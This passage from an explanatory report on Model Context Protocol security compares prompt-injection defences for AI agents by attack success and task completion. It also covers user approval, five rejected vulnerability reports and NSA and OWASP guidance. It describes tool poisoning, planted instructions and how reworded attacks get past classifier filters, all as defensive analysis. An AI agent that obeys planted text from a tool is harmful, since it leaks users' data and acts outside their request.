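| PIGuard | Screens text with a trained classifier | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those the request seems to need | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits calls to a plan and has a model look for conflicts | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Accepts sensitive values only if they come from the user | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
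| CaMeL | Separates the plan from the data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard appears to block the fixed attack every time, but it fails more than a quarter of the time once the attacker can revise the text. A filter has to recognise hostile text, which an attacker can keep rewording. Rewording helps much less against a rule about what the agent may do. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that many published defences failed against strong attackers who adapted to them, often with attack success rates above 90%.

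CaMeL was the most secure defence in the comparison. Revised attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of them. ROPE and Progent look like better compromises for GPT-4o-mini, although some of the same researchers worked on both ROPE and the benchmark. Progent reduced completion only slightly on the first set of tasks, but on a second, more open-ended set it reduced completion from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%.

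A defence can also do more harm than good on a model that already resists attacks. Revised attacks succeeded about 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. DRIFT reduced this to 1.5%, but task completion fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. Because resistance varies widely between models, a developer may gain more by switching to a more resistant model than by adding a filter to a weak one.

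### The user's approval

Asking the user to approve requests is often the last defence. The 31.7% attack success rate in the isolation test assumes that users review every request carefully, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge, and that assumption is optimistic. If users approved half of the hostile requests without reading them, the rate would rise to about 46.5%, almost the same as the 47.2% from the rule in the system prompt, which doesn't depend on a careful user.

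The US National Security Agency's (NSA) May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, warns that necessary approvals are often missing. Some products have no way to record approvals. In others, a server the user already trusts can gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval.

A host can make approval more useful by asking the user only about risky actions, such as sending private data to a new address. It can also block some forbidden calls without asking, which reduced leaks in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

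How users phrase a request also affects the risk. "Change my address to this one" leaves nothing for outside text to decide, whereas "do everything on my to-do list" lets whoever can edit the list choose the agent's actions. In *AutoDojo*, with PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, revised attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the action open. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases, but a similar gap appeared without any defence.

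### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of safeguards to four organisations before publishing their study. All five reports were rejected:

| Recipient | Subject | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software development kit | Changes after approval | The host should protect users by reviewing tool calls |
| LangChain | Unchecked information from servers | The library should pass the information on exactly as it receives it |
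| LangChain | Arguments not checked against a tool's schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation says servers are trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

The MCP maintainers described the right protection as "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". This is reasonable, because a malicious server won't announce that it has become malicious. The host sees every call before it runs and can stop a bad one, whatever caused it. But the specification only recommends showing users a tool's inputs, and some hosts hide them. The maintainers' objection doesn't apply to a fingerprint, which doesn't rely on the attacker's notification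 either.

LangChain says a library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The scanner results give this some support, since a built-in scanner would reject honest tools as well as hostile ones, and the developers of a general-purpose library can't know which servers a particular company trusts. That is a good reason not to force scanning on every developer, but LangChain could still offer scanning and fingerprinting as options. Its second reply is harder to defend, because checking arguments against a schema doesn't require judging what text means.

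Microsoft and deepset both assume that whoever connects a server has already decided to trust it. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but much less so for people who install servers from public registries, where an attacker can control a server by publishing one. deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

The researchers conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which those responsible for each layer leave security to another. They want the protocol to label descriptions by type and let clients detect changes, frameworks to scan descriptions and require approval for new ones, and companies to restrict which servers their agents can use. They also note that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, so a company that relies on the model alone has no assurance that the next version will be as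 safe.

### What official guidance recommends

The NSA addresses its guidance to organisations that adopt MCP and gives them most of the work. It recommends that they:

- separate tools that handle sensitive data from tools that handle public data
- run tools in isolated environments with only the access they need
- route outgoing connections through a filter that allows only specified addresses
- treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it to the next tool
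- log every call with its exact arguments
- sign messages so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

Separating tools and filtering connections are the most useful of these against hijacking, because they can still prevent theft after planted text has misled the model. Signing is less useful here, because a hostile server can sign its own poisoned description. The NSA doesn't report how much any of these measures reduces attacks. It wrote the guidance before the protocol's July 2026 revision, so some of its concerns about sessions apply only to older versions.

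The agency describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This favours large organisations, which can hire people to maintain filters and read logs, while Dana has to accept whatever protection her assistant's developer has built in.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, has a beta version of its list of the ten main risks for MCP. Tool poisoning is third and prompt injection is sixth. Most of the other entries are familiar software problems, such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions, compromised dependencies and missing logs. This mix fits the public record, in which faulty or hostile server code exposed users' data more often than misled models did. The list is useful for checking that a review hasn't missed a type of risk, but it doesn't measure how common each type is.

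### Is anyone responsible?

Some parties do take responsibility. Model providers train their models against planted instructions and publish test results, and several server developers have fixed faults after researchers reported them. Shaikh and Montaruli sent their reports to the makers of frameworks and of the protocol's development kit, not to the makers of finished hosts such as Claude Desktop or Cursor. The rejections they received therefore can't show whether host makers accept the job that the maintainers assign to them.

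The Model Context Protocol also assigns some duties clearly, such as getting the user's approval before a one-click installation of a local server and rejecting tokens issued for other services. But it only recommends running a local server in an isolated environment.

Some companies are also building protections outside their frameworks. Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* compares the company's Agent Governance Toolkit with the NSA's advice. Microsoft says the comparison is a self-assessment, not an independent audit, so it shows that the company is working on the problem but not that the toolkit is effective.

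The researchers are right about the narrower problem that most parties can name someone who should stop a poisoned description, but few have to do it themselves. The job often falls to the user, who is usually least able to do it because hosts may hide the description, changes to it or the arguments of the call. A host maker is much better placed, since it controls what the model reads, which calls run and what the user sees. Making host makers responsible by default would also match the MCP maintainers' position, provided the specification turned its main recommendations for hosts into requirements.
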